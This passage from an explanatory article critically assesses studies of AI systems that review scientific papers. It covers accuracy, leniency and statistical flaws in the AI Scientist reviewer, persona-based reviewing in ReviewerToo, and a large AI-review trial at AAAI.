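Combining five reviews was the only change that improved every measure, and the researchers adopted it. But the gain was only 4.5 points, and the margins of error for accuracy are about 10 points, which suggests the test used roughly 100 papers. When they ran the five-review version on 1,000 papers, its balanced accuracy was 69%, slightly below the plain prompt's result in the small test. They never ran the plain prompt on the larger set, so the benefit of combining reviews remains unknown. The two versions of the AI Scientist also had different results for which part helps, as one would expect if all the effects are small.

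The choice of model mattered more than any of these techniques. With the plain prompt, GPT-4o rejected 88% of the papers that had been accepted, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted 74% of those that had been rejected. All the models in both studies are now obsolete.

Telling o4-mini to reject when uncertain mostly raised its threshold for accepting papers. Its d′, the measure of discrimination used earlier for worked examples, was 1.16 with the plain prompt and 1.14 with the stricter one. Its simple accuracy still rose from 65% to 74%, because the correct decision for most of the papers was rejection.

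### Does it match human reviewers?

Sakana AI, the company that led the project, says the reviewer "matches human performance". The human baseline comes from the NeurIPS 2021 conference, which sent about 10% of its submissions to two separate committees. The second committee rejected 52% of the papers the first accepted and accepted 17% of those the first rejected. If the first committee's decisions count as correct, the second had a balanced accuracy of 65%.

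On ICLR papers from 2025, which were too recent to be in o4-mini's training data, the AI reviewer rejected 17% of the papers the conference had accepted and accepted 52% of those it had rejected. Its d′ was 0.90, the same as the human committee's, so it told the two groups apart about as well as a second committee, but it was far more lenient. The two d′ values come from papers at different conferences, however.

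This leniency matters for the claim that the reviewer exceeds human agreement on F1. F1 combines the share of accepted papers that the reviewer also accepts with the share of its acceptances that are right. The AI reviewer scored 0.67 on the 2025 papers, and the human committee scored 0.49. But F1 depends on the share of papers that were good enough to accept, which was 44% in the AI test and 27% in the human one. A reviewer that accepted all the 2025 papers would have scored 0.61.

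Yamada and colleagues also used the reviewer to show that the AI Scientist writes better papers when it has more computing power. Each point on their graph combines five reviews of each of six papers, and they calculated the standard error as if these were 30 independent observations. If reviews of the same paper have a correlation of 0.5, the 30 reviews provide only as much information as 10 independent ones, and the true standard error is about 1.7 times the one they calculated.

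AI committees can agree with each other and still be wrong if their reviewers share many of their errors, as Kohli's judges did. *APRES* (2026) found that committees of models could disagree with each other much less often than human committees did at NeurIPS, where the disagreement rate was 25.9% in 2014 and 23% in 2021. The paper interprets the lower rate as a more reliable signal of quality, but shared errors could also produce it.

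### Personas, meta-reviews and rebuttals

*ReviewerToo* gave one model, gpt-oss-120b, several reviewing styles, such as a theorist and an empiricist. It compared their recommendations with the decisions on 1,963 ICLR 2025 papers:

| Reviewer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Default style | 70.6% |
| Best single style (theorist) | 71.9% |
| Majority vote of all styles | 75.1% |
| Meta-review of all styles | 81.8% |
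| Average human reviewer | 83.9% |

The meta-review did much better than the vote. The meta-reviewer checked the reviewers' claims against the paper and a summary of related work and discarded those it couldn't support, which may explain the difference. But the gain wasn't reliable. A meta-review of the three best styles was right 74.8% of the time, and adding the default reviewer lowered this to 61.2%.

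These figures aren't comparable with those for the AI Scientist's reviewer. Two thirds of the accepted papers in this sample had been chosen for talks or special mention, compared with about 16% at the conference, and these are probably easier to tell from rejected papers. The human baselines also differ. The 83.9% for human reviewers is partly circular because their recommendations influenced the decisions that the study used as the correct answers, whereas the NeurIPS figure comes from two committees that worked separately.

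The drop after rebuttals, mentioned earlier, was 5 to 10 F1 points for three of the styles. Another AI agent wrote these rebuttals, so the drop shows how the reviewers react to a fluent defence of a paper and may not reflect how they would react to new evidence from its real authors.

Discussion among AI reviewers also has mixed results. *Discuss More, Comment Less* (2026) tests deliberation between reviewers as part of a system for automated research. It reports that the benefits of weighting and the effects on literature review quality varied between settings.

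### AI reviews at a real conference

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial, which took place at AAAI, a major AI conference, between August and November 2025. Each of the 22,977 papers in full review received one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations. They cost less than a dollar per paper, and the system produced all of them in under a day.

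In a voluntary survey, authors and committee members rated the AI reviews higher than the human ones on six of nine criteria. The biggest advantage, 0.67 points on a scale from −2 to 2, was in finding technical errors. The AI reviews were worse at keeping minor issues in proportion, made more technical errors themselves and gave slightly more unhelpful suggestions. Authors were more favourable than committee members, and only 13.8% of the committee members who answered said that the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper. Many people found the reviews useful, but the trial does not show that they improved the conference's decisions.

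The most common complaint in written comments was that the AI reviews were poor at judging a paper's novelty and significance. James Zou helped run a randomized experiment with AI assistance on roughly 20,000 human reviews. He similarly finds that AI is good at spotting gaps but that people are still needed for judgment calls, according to Stanford HAI's *AI's Growing Role as Scientific Peer Reviewer*.

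Biswas and colleagues also tested their system on published papers in which a model had planted 783 errors. The system reviewed each paper in five stages, covering its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It then drafted a full review, criticised the draft and revised it. The full system found 63.9% of the planted errors, compared with 42.9% for a single prompt.

Most of the gain seems to come from asking separate questions. The stage designed for each type of error found 61.4% before the system combined or criticised any findings. Later steps could lose findings. The significance stage found 53.2% of the errors it was designed to find, but only 44.8% appeared in the final review. The researchers didn't test the system without self-critique, so its contribution is unknown. They also counted only the planted errors each review found, not the false alarms, which favours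 a system that writes long reviews with many criticisms.
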